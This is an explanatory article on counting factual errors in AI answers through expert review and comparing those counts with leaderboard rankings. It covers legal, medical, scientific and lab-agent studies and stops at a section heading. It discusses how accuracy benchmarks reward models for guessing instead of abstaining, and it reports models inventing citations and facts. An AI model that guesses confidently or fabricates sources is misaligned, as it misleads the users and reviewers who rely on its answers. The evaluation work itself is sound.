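# Counting factual errors in AI answers by expert review, and whether the counts match model rankings

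## What counts as a hallucination, and what a model ranking measures

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write fluent answers to questions on almost any subject, but some of what they write is wrong. Researchers call these errors hallucinations. One way to measure them is to have experts, such as doctors for medical questions and lawyers for legal ones, mark every false or unsupported statement in the answers. Most people who compare models instead use public leaderboards, which rank models by test scores or users' votes. A hospital choosing a model can look up a leaderboard in a minute, while an expert error count for its own kind of question may not exist. It therefore matters whether leaderboards and expert error counts put models in the same order, which depends on what each measures.

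### False, unsupported and unfaithful claims

Suppose a patient asks a model about metformin, a common drug for type 2 diabetes, and gets this (invented) answer:

> Metformin lowers blood sugar mainly by reducing the glucose that the liver releases. Nausea and diarrhoea are common side effects. Years of use can lower vitamin B12 levels. Metformin often causes dangerously low blood sugar when taken on its own. People who take it at breakfast lose more weight than people who take it at dinner.

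A single sentence in an AI answer often makes several claims, or statements that a reader can check separately. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. Evaluators therefore often split an answer into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own.

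The first three claims about metformin are true. The claim about low blood sugar is false, since metformin alone rarely has that effect. If the reviewer searches the literature and finds no study that compares the two groups, the breakfast claim is unsupported, though it could still be true. In the broad sense, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, so in that case this answer contains two.

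Suppose the patient had pasted in a pharmacy leaflet that does not mention vitamin B12 and asked for a summary. The B12 claim would still be true, but it would be unfaithful to the source. A summary can also be faithful but false, if it repeats a mistake in the leaflet. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, a user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering might not, because it is true.

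Definitions also differ in other ways, and each gives a different result for the metformin answer. Liu and colleagues sort claims into true, false and unknown, and count an answer as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. The breakfast claim is unknown, so it would not be enough to make the answer a hallucination. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, count any statement that an expert judges incoherent, incorrect or unverified, provided the model states it without qualification. Adding "may" or "possibly" to the breakfast claim could therefore exclude it. But they also treat a statement with no cited source as unverified, so on a strict reading all five sentences would count, including the three true ones. The definition in Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026), in *Quantifying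 Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks*, is broader in another way because it includes irrelevant content and failures to follow instructions, so an accurate paragraph about insulin would count.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as output that conflicts with the user's input or the model's training data. It treats truth about the world separately, as factuality. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked after the 2024 Paris games for the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo, it is wrong but has not hallucinated by this definition. The distinction is useful to people who build models, but a doctor reviewing an answer cannot check it against the training data. Expert reviews therefore mostly measure factuality, along with whether the sources the reviewer has at hand support the answer.

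In *ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023), specialists judged answers to their own questions. They rated whether every word of a claim was correct, on a five-step scale, and separately rated whether the accompanying evidence supported it. These separate ratings identify true claims with useless citations, which a single yes-or-no label would group with either the errors or the properly supported claims.

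### Counting by claim and by answer

Once reviewers have labelled the claims, there are two common ways to turn the labels into a rate. The claim-level rate is the share of all checked claims that are wrong or unsupported. The answer-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one such claim (some studies require at least one major error). Add two more invented answers to the one about metformin:

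| Answer | Claims | False | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Asthma inhalers | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Tetanus boosters | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the 20 claims are wrong or unsupported, so the claim-level rate is 15%. Two of the three answers contain at least one of these claims, so the answer-level rate is 67%. Either number could accurately be reported in a headline. If the reviewers had counted only false claims, the rates would have been 5% and 33%. Longer answers also tend to raise the answer-level rate because they have more room for at least one mistake.

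The claim-level rate can be computed by pooling all the claims or by averaging the rates of individual answers. Min and colleagues compute the share of supported claims in each answer and then average over answers, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. For the three answers above, their method gives an error rate of (40% + 10% + 0%) / 3, or about 17%, compared with 15% when the claims are pooled.

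An abstention, in which the model declines to answer or says that it does not know, complicates both rates. If the model had declined the metformin question, only 15 claims would remain, one of them unsupported, and the claim-level rate would fall from 15% to 7%. The answer-level rate would be one in three if the evaluator counted the abstention as an answer without errors, or one in two if the evaluator left it out. Min and colleagues leave abstentions out, and they point out that a model can raise its score by abstaining often or by stating fewer facts. In Malaviya and colleagues' 2023 study, one system that searched a fixed collection of web pages before answering abstained on 38% of questions, while several others never abstained. Abstaining prevents hallucination, as Bang and colleagues note, but it also gives the user no knowledge, so a rate published without its abstention count is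 hard to interpret.

### Why experts do the checking, and what it costs

Only some questions need an expert to check the answers. Min and colleagues hired freelancers to compare biographies with Wikipedia, and most of that work takes patience but little training. Checking answers about medicine and law takes more training because the evidence itself needs interpreting. In one of Malaviya and colleagues' examples, a model wrote that calcium carbonate raises the pH of water, but its source said only that alkalis do. The human reviewer knew that calcium carbonate is an alkali and accepted the claim as fully supported. An automatic checker, which is a language model that labels claims, rejected it.

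Automatic scoring can go wrong when nobody from the field has helped design it. Norman and colleagues had a political consultant and a physician answer 64 questions between them, put the same questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and used a program to score both sets of answers for hallucination. The program rated the physician's answers as considerably more hallucinated than the model's. It counted factual-sounding statements and looked for references, and doctors talking to patients make many such statements without citing anything. When pressed for a source, the physician said "med school." The study had only one doctor and an old model, and its metrics measured style more than truth, so it is evidence against that kind of scoring, not against every automatic checker. It also makes a fair case for involving experts when a benchmark is designed, not only at the end.

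Malaviya and colleagues tested a checker that split claims into atomic ones, searched Google for each and had GPT-3.5 Turbo judge it. They measured the checker by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. It scored 0.92 on claims the experts thought correct and 0.12 on claims they did not, mostly because it missed claims in the second group. A checker like that is close to useless for counting errors, however high its overall accuracy. Newer models may well do better, but someone with the right training has to test the checker before anyone relies on its counts.

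Experts are fallible too. The specialists in *ExpertQA* called only a little over half the claims "definitely correct", perhaps because it is hard to be certain in a few minutes. Two experts may also disagree, and researchers measure their agreement with kappa, a statistic that corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

Expert time is expensive at market rates. Min and colleagues' freelancers cost about $4 per biography. Malaviya and colleagues paid experts $15 an hour, and each answer took almost 14 minutes, which comes to about $3.50. Colelough and colleagues, at the US National Library of Medicine, estimated $0.68 per item for their first checking task and $2.65 for their second, based on $20 an hour. Norman and colleagues report that medical, legal and scientific consultants commonly charge several hundred dollars an hour. At $300 an hour, a 14-minute review costs about $70, and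 reviewing 100 answers from each of eight models would cost about $55,000. Norman and colleagues argue that this is tiny next to the cost of training a model, and that expert knowledge stays useful across generations of models. That is true of questions and reference answers, but less so of error counts, because someone has to read the new answers that each new model writes.

### Three kinds of ranking

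The most familiar kind of ranking orders models by their score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers. The score is usually accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. SimpleQA, for example, has 4,326 short factual questions. Benchmarks like this cost little to score, and anyone can repeat the scoring, but they cover only questions with an agreed answer.

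Preference rankings come from votes. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known platform of this type, a visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes it, the visitor then votes for one of the two answers, calls it a tie or rejects both as bad, and learns the models' names only afterwards. By January 2024 the site had gathered about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, according to Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*. To turn the votes into an order, the platform fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every language model a single score *s* such that the gap between two scores predicts how often one beats the other:

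P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

Two models with equal scores are equally likely to win. Leaderboards usually scale scores so that a 400-point gap means odds of about 10 to 1 (*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, 2026). Giving each model a single score is a simplification. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.8 million Arena votes and found that contests between closely related models are more lopsided than their scores imply. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while results against other models implied 60.3%. Correcting for this hardly changed the order of the leaderboard, which is what a comparison with error counts needs.

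Experts can also rank answers directly. The clinicians in Colelough and colleagues' study saw a reference answer and eight anonymous model answers in random order, sorted the eight from best to worst, and labelled each one good, okay or bad. Experts like these can spot factual errors, but their ranking is an overall judgement that may also reflect other qualities.

To compare two rankings, researchers use a rank correlation, which runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). Take four invented models, with rank 1 for the fewest errors, the most votes or the highest benchmark score:

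| Model | Errors | Votes | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Spearman's ρ uses the difference *d* between each model's two ranks. With *n* models and no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). For the error and vote rankings, the squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Kendall's τ takes the number of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. Four models make six pairs, and only A and B swap places, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

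In the benchmark column, Model A has the worst score despite having the fewest errors. This reverses its order with each of the other three models, which keep their order among themselves. Three pairs therefore agree and three disagree, so τ is 0. Spearman's ρ is −0.2 because it squares rank differences, which gives more weight to A's three-place drop. If a study instead correlates raw error rates with quality scores, agreement appears as a negative correlation, because fewer errors go with higher scores.

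### Why the orders might match or differ

One would expect error counts to match model rankings because a more capable model knows more, so it should answer more test questions correctly, please more users and make fewer mistakes. Chiang and colleagues also report that Arena votes agree well with expert raters' judgements, which suggests that voters consider more than an answer's charm.

Rankings based on votes could still differ from error counts. A voter who asks a medical question often cannot tell whether the answer is right, and may judge it by its length, confident tone or neat formatting. The platform offers a "style control" that adjusts the scores for length and formatting. Many prompts, such as requests for poems, also have little to do with facts, so a model can win votes on them without being more accurate.

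With benchmarks the trouble is guessing. Accuracy gives a wrong answer and an "I don't know" the same zero, so a model loses nothing by guessing, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue. Figures for two models on SimpleQA, from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), show how far this can go:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
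|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Subtracting a point for every error, a scheme Kalai and colleagues discuss, reverses their order, with o4-mini scoring −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scoring −4. Leaving out abstentions narrows the difference in error rates to 76% for o4-mini against 54% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. These are short questions with one right answer each, and a model writing several paragraphs can be cautious in other ways, such as hedging or leaving out a doubtful detail.

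Experts who notice factual errors may still rank models on other qualities, since a thorough answer with one error can be more useful than a thin answer with none. In *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, a study of models that analysed the causes of safety incidents, radiation oncology researchers found fabricated or inaccurate information in 11% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29% for Grok 3, 32% for GPT-4o and 61% for o3. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the lowest error rate, also generally got the highest expert ratings. But the experts found all four models satisfactory on relevance, reasoning and overall performance, including o3, which had errors in most of its cases.

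## Specialist panels reviewing answers in their own field

Researchers who recruit experts to check AI answers have to decide what each expert sees and marks. The expert may judge sentences or whole answers, with or without a reference, and may or may not know which model wrote the text. Research groups in law, physics and environmental science have made these choices differently, and each choice leaves some kinds of error undetected.

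### Experts judge answers to their own questions

Malaviya and colleagues recruited the specialists for *ExpertQA* (2023) through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. They accepted people with formal education in their field and at least three years of work in it. The 524 participants, from 32 fields, wrote 2,177 questions that had come up at work or that they were curious about. One participant asked for the stage and treatment of an oesophageal cancer in a 48-year-old woman. Another asked whether a court can ever consider illegally obtained evidence that points directly to the defendant's guilt. Of the 524 participants, 484 later judged the answers to their own questions.

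Five systems built on GPT-4, along with Microsoft's Bing Chat, wrote the answers and gave citations. Software split each answer into sentences, about six on average, and the researchers treated each sentence as one claim because finer splitting would have cost considerably more. The expert then chose from these labels:

| What the expert judged | Options |
|---|---|
| Usefulness of the answer | Useful, partially useful, not useful |
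| Relevance of the claim | Four steps, from very relevant to uninformative |
| Truth of the claim | Five steps, from definitely correct to definitely incorrect |
| Support from the cited evidence | Complete, partial or incomplete, missing, broken link |
| Reliability of the source | Reliable, somewhat reliable, not reliable |
| Need for a citation | Yes, no |

Finally, the expert rewrote the claims, aiming to make each one true and back it with a reliable source.

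In many fields, the experts rated more than 85% of claims as probably or definitely correct, but about 35% of claims in medicine and 31% in law lacked full support from their citations. About 51% of medical claims cited sources that the experts did not consider fully reliable. Experts rated 87% to 89% of GPT-4's answers useful, compared with 73% to 80% for systems that searched before answering. But when GPT-4 supplied web addresses from memory, the pages usually had nothing to do with the claim. GPT-4 working from memory would therefore rank above the search systems on usefulness but below them on citation support.

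People who write a question know what they want from the answer, so they can spot padding. The question writers rated 30% to 40% of claims as less than very relevant, including sentences that only restated the question. But they may not know the answer, especially if they asked out of curiosity, and each answer had only one judge. To check the labels, the researchers reviewed 60 questions in engineering and 60 in medicine, fields in which they had expertise, and agreed with more than 85% of the labels for most properties. They could see the existing labels as they did this, which is an easier test than having two people label the same claims separately.

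The sentence is also a coarse unit for counting errors, since one wrong date makes a sentence with four true details count as wrong. Leaving out the best treatment for the cancer would not affect an answer's claim labels, though the expert could still rate the answer lower for usefulness.

### A yes/no flag and boxes around citations

Busy specialists may not have time to fully label every sentence in an answer. Environmental scientists tried a quicker way to review answers about life cycle assessment (LCA), which estimates a product's environmental impact from raw materials to disposal. In *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA*, Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues (2025) collected 168 reviews from 17 practitioners, covering 11 models and 22 short tasks. The team asked for reviewers with at least five years of professional experience but relied on them to report it honestly.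 The models answered without web search.

Each reviewer saw the task and the answer but not the model's name. The reviewer first answered a yes/no question about whether the answer included any inaccurate or misleading information. If the task called for citations, the reviewer then drew a box around each one and chose a colour to show whether it was correct and relevant, real but irrelevant, nonexistent, or real but inaccessible to the reviewer. The reviewer then scored scientific accuracy and quality of explanation from 1 to 4, and finally answered yes/no questions about format and harmful content.

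Reviewers flagged 37.2% of the answers. The models with the lowest and highest rates were:

| Model | Flagged as inaccurate or misleading | Mean accuracy score (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25% | 2.83 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 25% | 2.75 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 25% | 2.38 |
| Gemma 3 | 55.5% | 2.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.5% | 2.25 |

Llama 4 Maverick ties for the fewest flags but only for sixth place out of 11 on accuracy, although the same reviewers made both judgements. With about 15 reviews per model on average, chance could explain this gap. Flags and accuracy scores also measure different things, since one slip in an otherwise good answer is enough for a flag. In a trial run, reviewers said they might also flag an accurate answer because of its explanation or formatting. DeepSeek-R1's flag rate may partly reflect the survey's layout, which confused reviewers by running the model's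 long reasoning notes together with its answer. Elsewhere the paper puts the share of answers with factual errors at around one in five, but the 37% figure is better documented and is broken down by model.

Donaldson and colleagues define hallucination as unfaithful or nonsensical content, and they measure it through citations because a reviewer can check those objectively. They report that some models invented up to 40% of their citations. However, the formula they print for a model's "hallucination score" on one question is

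h = x / N

where *x* is the number of correct citations and *N* is the number of citations in the answer. A model with ten correct citations out of ten would have a hallucination score of 100%. The printed formula is probably a slip, because the paper treats low rates as good and describes the Claude, Mistral, Nova and OpenAI models as having no citations that reviewers marked as hallucinated.

Reversing the formula to 1 − *x*/*N* still leaves the meaning of the rate unclear. A hypothetical answer might have ten citations, of which six are correct, two do not exist, one is real but irrelevant and one is behind a paywall. The printed formula gives 60% and the reversed one gives 40%. Dividing only by the citations that reviewers could verify, as the researchers suggest at one point, gives three in nine, or 33%. Only 20% of the citations are invented. The 40% figure may therefore include real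 papers on the wrong subject.

The coloured boxes are good at catching invented papers, but they would miss a real paper on the right subject that does not support the claim it is cited for. The yes/no flag covers the whole answer, so it doesn't record which statements were wrong or how many. Only a handful of answers had more than one reviewer, so Donaldson and colleagues could not measure inter-rater reliability. It might have been low, because LCA questions often have no agreed answer. For example, published estimates of emissions from bioenergy range from −56 to 163 grams of CO₂ equivalent per megajoule, depending on what the analyst includes.

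### Checking whether the cited source supports the answer

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) compared three commercial legal research tools with GPT-4 working without a database. The tools search a legal database and pass the results to a language model, a design their companies had advertised as a way to avoid hallucinations. The researchers coded whether each answer was true and whether the sources it cited supported it, because a lawyer who cites a real case for something it does not hold can be in as much trouble as one who cites an invented case.

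The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before running them, so that they could not pick questions that made the tools look bad. The set included bar exam questions, points on which courts disagree, and questions that rest on a false premise. Using their own legal expertise, the researchers scored every answer by hand. They first decided whether it was correct, incorrect or a refusal, and an answer with any inaccurate information counted as incorrect. If it was correct, they checked whether its citations supported it. Their example question is whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

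| Answer | Coding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Correct but misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct but ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No | Incorrect | Hallucinated |
| The tool declines to answer | Refusal | Incomplete |

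A hallucination in this study is thus an answer that contains a false statement or wrongly presents a source as support. These are answer-level rates:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | Over 1 in 6 |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to a chart from the study by Magesh and colleagues that appears in *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), an article on the legal technology site LLRX. The comparison somewhat favours the legal tools, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". They wanted it to cite cases and commit to answers as the other tools do, but the instruction may have made it guess where it would otherwise have abstained.

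Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate in the last column is close to that of Lexis+ AI mainly because it so often gave incomplete answers. Excluding incomplete answers, the rate is about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and roughly half for Ask Practical Law AI. Westlaw's longer answers probably added to its rate. They averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI.

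Reading the cited cases let the reviewers catch errors that a check for invented citations would miss. Lexis+ AI described a rule about searching a car for a driver's documents as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. Westlaw attributed a holding to the US Supreme Court when the court had held the opposite. The reviewers could also look for the causes of errors by comparing each answer with the documents the tool had retrieved. Faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations but only 28% of those from Lexis+ AI, where poor retrieval was the most common problem.

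To test the coding, a fourth person labelled 48 answers from the written instructions alone, without seeing the original labels. The two sets of labels for the final outcome, which the published rates use, agreed on 85.4% of the answers (kappa 0.77). That is good agreement for a task that involves reading case law.

The procedure counts an answer as correct if it gets part of the law right and leaves the rest of the question unanswered. It treats an answer with one wrong detail the same as one that is entirely wrong. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that an overruled case, which they coded as misgrounded, may still help a lawyer start a search. They deliberately chose hard questions, so their rates do not estimate how often a lawyer would meet an error in ordinary use. The answers date from spring 2024, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the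 tools appear to be older versions.

### Grading against a rubric

Counting false statements makes less sense when specialists still disagree about what is true. One such subject is high-temperature superconductivity, the ability of some copper compounds to carry current without resistance at temperatures that are very low but far higher than older theories allowed. For *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (2025), Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues assembled 12 specialists, who wrote 67 questions. Some have numerical answers, and others concern open disputes.

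Four of the six systems, ChatGPT, Perplexity, Claude and Gemini, could search the web. The other two, Google's NotebookLM and a custom system, worked from 1,726 experimental papers, and the custom system could also show figures from them. The researchers gathered the papers mainly from the references of review articles that the experts had recommended. They collected the answers in December 2024 and removed the systems' names. Nine experts then graded the answers 0 (bad), 1 (OK) or 2 (good) on balance between perspectives, factual comprehensiveness, succinctness and support from evidence. Two experts graded images for the two systems that regularly supplied them. The researchers kept a grade only if the same expert had graded all the systems on that question and criterion, so a harsh grader could not lower the scores of just one system.

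In their summary of the results, two of the researchers, Venugopalan and Kim (2026), in *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*, put NotebookLM first overall and the custom system second. NotebookLM, Gemini and the custom system were the top three for both balance and comprehensiveness. Guo and colleagues plot the average scores in a chart and tabulate p-values for the differences. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if two systems really performed alike, so small values count as evidence of a real difference:

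| Compared with | NotebookLM, comprehensiveness | NotebookLM, evidence | Custom system, comprehensiveness | Custom system, evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.0002 | 0.011 | 0.61 | 0.017 |
| Perplexity | 0.0003 | 0.036 | 0.62 | 0.005 |
| Claude | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 0.21 | 0.002 |
| Gemini | 0.033 | 0.012 | 0.14 | 0.030 |
| Custom system | 0.0007 | <0.0001 | – | – |

The paper concludes that both systems with selected papers outperformed the four web systems. This is fairly secure for NotebookLM, which ranked first, but much less so for the custom system, which ranked second. The custom system's comprehensiveness scores are statistically indistinguishable from those of all four web systems. Its evidence scores do differ from theirs, but probably not always in its favour. NotebookLM beat the custom system on evidence much more clearly than it beat ChatGPT, Perplexity or Gemini.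 Because the experts graded all the systems on the same questions, this suggests that the custom system scored below those three and above only Claude.

The two accounts also differ on how succinct NotebookLM was. Guo and colleagues give it a slight advantage, whereas Venugopalan and Kim call it the least succinct of the six. Venugopalan and Kim's description fits the experts' comments better, since these included complaints that NotebookLM sometimes overdid its lists of competing views.

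Those lists raise a problem for the blinding, because a grader who had seen a few answers in that format could probably recognise the next one. The researchers had instructed NotebookLM to summarise the major perspectives on each question, and balance between perspectives was one of the grading criteria. Some of NotebookLM's lead on balance may therefore come from the instruction and not from the papers.

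The rubric is good at penalising omissions. For one question about the evidence for a proposed transition at absolute zero, the experts listed ten lines of evidence a full answer should include, and even the best answers covered only a small subset. But the rubric has no separate criterion for false statements. In an answer about how electrons pair up in these materials, NotebookLM cited neutron scattering as evidence, but that technique does not probe this pairing and none of the cited papers mention it. The same answer repeated an outdated claim that later papers in its own collection had corrected. A grader might lower the evidence score for such errors or mention them in the comments, but nobody could calculate an error rate from the grades.

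### Deciding first which claims are worth checking

Many sentences in an AI answer are hard to call true or false. "Photosynthesis is a fascinating process" is an opinion, and counting it as a correct claim would understate the error rate. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026), annotators therefore first decided whether a claim was scientifically worth checking. If it was, they judged whether it was factual, using a reference document that combined a survey paper on the topic with snippets from a web search.

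The study compares 18 models, including several fine-tuned, or trained further, on scientific papers. Each model wrote paragraphs of about 200 words on 2,500 scientific concepts, and automatic checkers scored them. The fine-tuned models did slightly worse overall than the general ones. The human review was a pilot to test the checkers. Two annotators in each of five broad fields, all with at least a bachelor's degree in their field, reviewed 958 claims about 50 concepts. The other studies required more expertise, and the researchers accept that a bachelor's degree may not be enough for very specialised topics. The claims came from GPT-4o-mini and Perplexity's Sonar, neither of which is one of the fine-tuned models, so the annotators' factuality judgements do not directly test the study's main finding.

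The annotators often disagreed at both steps:

| Field | Worth checking (kappa) | Factual (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| All fields | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Physical sciences and mathematics | 0.43 | – |
| Life sciences | – | 0.57 |
| Arts and humanities | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The annotators' raw agreement was 77% on the first judgement and 72% on the second. Kappa is much lower because most claims received the same label, which makes chance agreement common. Still, they disagreed about whether to check nearly a quarter of the claims, and that changes the denominator of any error rate. If one annotator finds 10 unsupported claims among 100, and another considers 20 of the supported claims not worth checking, the error rate rises from 10% to 12.5% though the number of errors is the same.

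The filter can also remove errors that matter. Abu Ahmad and colleagues treat overclaiming, such as exaggerating how certain or general a finding is, as a separate kind of hallucination, and note that such statements are usually not worth checking by their definition. The filter could therefore remove a sentence like "This method has transformed every branch of medicine" at the first step, even though it misleads the reader.

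Showing everyone the same reference makes the second step more consistent, but the labels then depend on its quality, and the web results in this study sometimes came from social media. A true claim is likely to look unsupported if neither the survey paper nor the snippets mention it, and a false claim could look supported if a poor web page repeats it. The researchers also chose concepts with both high and low automatic scores, so the share of unsupported claims in the sample is not an estimate of how often the two models make errors.

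One annotator separately looked up 115 citations from two other models, SciTulu-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that only 35 existed. Of those, 25 were relevant to the topic, and the 10 irrelevant ones were all in the arts and humanities. The annotator did not check whether the relevant papers supported the paragraphs, a step that Magesh and colleagues added for law.

### Grading an AI agent's laboratory work

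AI agents now run experiments as well as answer questions, so an expert may have to review many hours of work instead of a few paragraphs. Gomez, Bittner and colleagues (2026), in *HERA*, applied claim-by-claim grading to an agent that measures tiny electronic devices at very low temperatures. Its main task was to work out how stacked sheets of graphene, a one-atom-thick form of carbon, line up. An expert had measured the same devices beforehand and sealed the conclusions.

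The researchers tested how much the agent depends on its knowledge base, which holds the laboratory's measurement methods and rules of evidence. They ran two Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, with the full knowledge base and with a version that kept only the software tools. A language model extracted 151 claims from the agents' notebooks and chat transcripts and sorted them into inferences from data, decisions about what to measure and final verdicts. The researchers split the claims into 561 separately checkable items and shuffled the claims so the expert could not tell which session each came from. The expert graded each item correct, partly correct or wrong.

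With only the tools, Opus 5 named the wrong arrangement of layers and Fable 5 named the right one. Each model based its answer on four lines of evidence, two of which the expert graded wrong. Fable 5 would still have passed a test that compared only the final answer with an answer key. In the claim grades, decisions about what to measure scored well in all five sessions on the four-layer device, while inferences from the data scored worst in the two sessions without the full knowledge base.

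A second expert graded 145 of the items, also without knowing which session each came from, and gave the same grade as the first on 65% of them. Weighted kappa, which counts larger disagreements more heavily, was 0.38. The second expert was more lenient, and about 80% of the disagreements were by a single grade. Under each expert's grades, every session with the full knowledge base scored higher than both sessions without it. This agreement is encouraging for using such grades to rank systems, even though the experts disagreed on many single items.

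Shuffling the claims hides more than removing a name, because the expert never sees the style and structure of a whole answer. But it also removes context, and an expert grading separate claims cannot grade a measurement that the agent failed to make. Gomez and colleagues therefore had the first expert read each session's notebooks in full and decide whether the work already answered the question, would answer it after a new analysis or new measurements, or could not answer it at all. At this stage the expert's most common criticism was that the agents should have taken higher-resolution data. The expert who graded all the sessions also helped write the knowledge base. Shuffling protects the claim grades from any bias this might cause, but not the judgments based on full notebooks.

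### Blinding, references, severity and omissions

The procedures differ most in how they handle four things:

| Study | What reviewers could not see | What they checked against | How they recorded severity | How they treated omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ExpertQA* | No blinding in the described procedure | Their own knowledge and the cited evidence | Not recorded | Only through overall usefulness |
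| Life cycle assessment | Model name | Their own knowledge, plus a search for each citation | Not recorded | No separate question |
| Legal research tools | First label, for the fourth reviewer | The law and the cited sources | Not recorded | Partial answers counted as correct |
| Superconductivity | System name | Their own knowledge of the literature | Not recorded | A grade for comprehensiveness |
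| Scientific fine-tuning | No blinding in the described procedure | A survey paper and web snippets | Not recorded | Not assessed |
| Laboratory agent | Session, for the claim grades | Their own expertise | "Partly correct" as a middle grade | Only in the reading of whole sessions |

Blinding matters most when reviewers have to use judgement, such as when they score an explanation or flag "misleading" content, and less when they check whether a cited paper exists. If reviewers know which model wrote an answer, its reputation could sway them either way on a borderline claim, and even a small bias could reverse the ranking of two models with similar error rates.

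A fixed reference document gives every reviewer the same basis for judging an answer, but it can be wrong or incomplete. Reviewers who rely on their own knowledge can accept a true claim that the document leaves out, but they may also miss a model's error if they would make the same one themselves. The clinicians in Colelough and colleagues' review of eight models had a reference answer in front of them, an approach somewhere between these two.

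None of the six procedures recorded how much harm an error could do. HERA's middle grade comes closest, but "partly correct" describes how wrong a statement is, not what would happen if someone acted on it. In the earlier metformin answer, the false warning about low blood sugar could lead a patient to stop taking a useful drug, while the claim about breakfast would at worst change when the patient takes it. A yes/no flag would be the same if the answer contained either error or both, and a claim count would weight the two equally.

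That answer also omits the warning that people with severe kidney disease should not take metformin. A physician using the superconductivity rubric could take points off for this, and one using the *ExpertQA* labels could call the answer only partially useful. The omission does not change the claim-level error rate of two in five, but including the warning would have lowered it to two in six. A model that instead left out the breakfast claim would have an even lower rate, one in four, without giving the warning the patient most needs.

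## Clinicians ranking eight models and marking their errors

Colelough and colleagues, at the US National Library of Medicine, report both error rates and rankings for eight models that answered medical questions, so readers can see whether the models with fewer errors also rank higher. In their first experiment, reviewers checked questions and answers that a single model had written from textbooks. In the second, reviewers compared the eight models' answers to questions from that set.

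The earlier paper *Overview of the ClinIQLink 2025 Shared Task on Medical Question-Answering* (Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2025) describes the same questions and what appears to be the same ranking exercise, as part of a public competition. The two papers differ on several details, some of which affect how much the main result can be trusted.

### A model writes 5,543 questions and answers

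Published medical tests often end up in training data, so a model can score well on them from memory. To avoid this, Colelough and colleagues took paragraphs from public-domain medical textbooks and had Meta's Llama 70B write a new question and answer from each one. However, the textbooks themselves could easily have been in the models' training data.

The questions come in seven formats. Four are true/false, multiple choice, lists (pick every correct option) and short answers. A fifth, "multi-hop", requires several steps of reasoning. In the other two, called "inverse" formats, the model has to find a mistake. In one example on the ClinIQLink website, the model receives a question about which area of skin the second thoracic nerve mainly serves, along with a wrong answer (the upper back), and has to explain the error. In another, it receives a five-step argument about nerve signals to the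 face and has to find the faulty step.

This experiment therefore tests something quite different from a chatbot's replies to users. Llama was given the source paragraph and could choose what to ask, which should make errors rarer. But it also had to write wrong options and, for the inverse formats, convincing wrong answers with correct explanations of why they were wrong, which a chatbot rarely has to do. Colelough and colleagues apply the resulting error rate, almost one in five, to people who use these systems in the real world, but the experiment can't support that.

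### Turning flags into a hallucination rate

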